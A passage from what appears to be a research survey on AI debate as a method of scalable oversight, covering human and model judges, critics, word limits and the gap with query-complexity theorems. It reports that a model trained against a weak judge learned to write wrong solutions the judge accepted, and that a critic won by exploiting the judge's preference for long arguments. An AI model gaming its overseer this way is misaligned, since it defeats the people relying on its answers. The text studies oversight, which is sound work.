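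The order of speaking also mattered. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right, and 59% when that speaker was wrong. On the scale that puts the effect of the tricks at 8.6 points, being right had an effect of about two points. Four stories are too few for a precise comparison, especially since each story always used the same order. The task was also hard because the innocent suspect was the one whom readers of the original story had most suspected. Even so, the result counts against the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

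Two other patterns could help in designing better debates, although neither proves a cause. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Judges who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. But judges answered the question about tricks only after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

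*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which no text was hidden and the judges were limited by their own knowledge. The 507 participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. Each person first chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

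Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, in which people could question a single adviser. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but that group also started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the nine-point gap between the final figures could easily be due to chance.

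Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative. Of the judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

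Michael found that GPT-4 was a poor debater. The new results come from a different task, but they suggest that this isn't true of later models. They also cast doubt on the idea that debate helps only when the judge can't see a text. But 57.6% is still a low score when chance is 50%, and an overseer could not safely rely on it.

### Language models as judges

Developers can't put a person in every training debate, so they need models that can judge in people's place. Carro and colleagues tested such judges on the same material, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers therefore have to test each model they want to use as a judge.

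An explanation for such differences may lie in whether the judge can use what the critic knows. Elasky and colleagues gave judges the full problem and a proposed solution, so nothing was hidden. One model proposed the solution and another agreed or disagreed with it. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike the advisers in many earlier trials, it never had to defend an answer that somebody else had assigned. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles:

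| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 points |

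The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and summarised the disagreement instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

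Kenton and others reported in 2024 that debate doesn't consistently beat a judge's own answer when the judge can see all the evidence. The newer results support that for weak pairs of models but not for strong ones. They also give developers a reason to measure in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

The models in all these trials had not been trained for the debates they took part in. Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but did not use those answers in the training. A weaker model judged each solution. When the judge worked alone, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without,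 compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

The critic needed a word limit for this to work. Without one, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge preferred long arguments. Liu and colleagues tried to exploit the same weakness in people, but here a model found it through training, without anyone suggesting it. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and his colleagues note that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a valid objection. So restricting what the judge reads can protect it, as Christiano hoped, even when the limit is far looser than his.

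Debate may not be the best use of two models when neither is trying to mislead the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models tried to resolve their disagreement together while a weaker judge relied on the transcript, and this beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The theorems about debate don't cover this arrangement. Their guarantees against a dishonest debater depend on the other debater gaining by exposing it, and cooperating models may lack that incentive.

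### The gap between the experiments and the theorems

The most important difference between these experiments and the theorems about debate query complexity is in what the judge can't read. In the theorems, the judge may look anywhere in the input and the transcript, but only at a few places. In the experiments, the judge reads the entire transcript but sees only the parts of the source that the debaters show. Liu and colleagues' participants had to mark every speech as read before they could vote. These trials therefore test whether people can judge a short argument, not whether a judge can decide a long one while reading very little of it.

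The theorems also assume that the debater who is right plays perfectly and that both debaters know the judge's decision rule. The digit game comes closest to meeting these assumptions, because its debaters could use the actual judge to search for good moves. A language model that has only been told to argue for one side may miss its best argument, and it can't reliably predict how an unfamiliar judge will react. Debates between such models can therefore fail without contradicting any theorem, and their success doesn't show that the judge could resist a debater trained to deceive that judge.

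Most of the debates are also too short to test debate's full theoretical power, because debate reaches PSPACE only if the number of statements grows with the size of the problem. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique was enough and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference, though Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they weakened the judge further. But an answer, a critique and a rebuttal are only three statements, which leaves little room for the kind of obfuscation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to counter.

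None of these experiments restricts its judge to a set of inputs small enough to test in full. Even for the digit judge, there are about 16 billion ways to choose four pixels from a 28-by-28-pixel picture, more than 150 times the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano considered fairly safe. There are about 300 trillion ways to choose six pixels, and the judge had seen fewer than four million examples in training.

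### How the judge's reading grows with the task

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on debate query complexity explicitly leaves open whether debates between real language models need only logarithmically many queries. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how many they need.

Such an experiment would have to vary the size of the task while holding the judge's accuracy fixed. For example, debaters could argue over contracts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clauses, and researchers could measure how little of the contract and the debate a judge could read and still be right 90% of the time. If the required reading grows logarithmically, each tenfold increase in contract length should add about the same amount. If it grows tenfold each time, debate saves the judge only a constant share of the work.

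The existing studies vary things other than the length of the task. The digit game compares four pixels with six, but all its pictures are the same size. Guan and colleagues counted queries in their own test with digits, but they used a single honest prover and a program in place of the human. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that measured how oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger relative to its overseer. In that study, debate did best of four kinds of oversight game at a given gap in strength, but its success rate fell as the gap widened. This result concerns the debaters' ability, which the theorem on query complexity does not cover.
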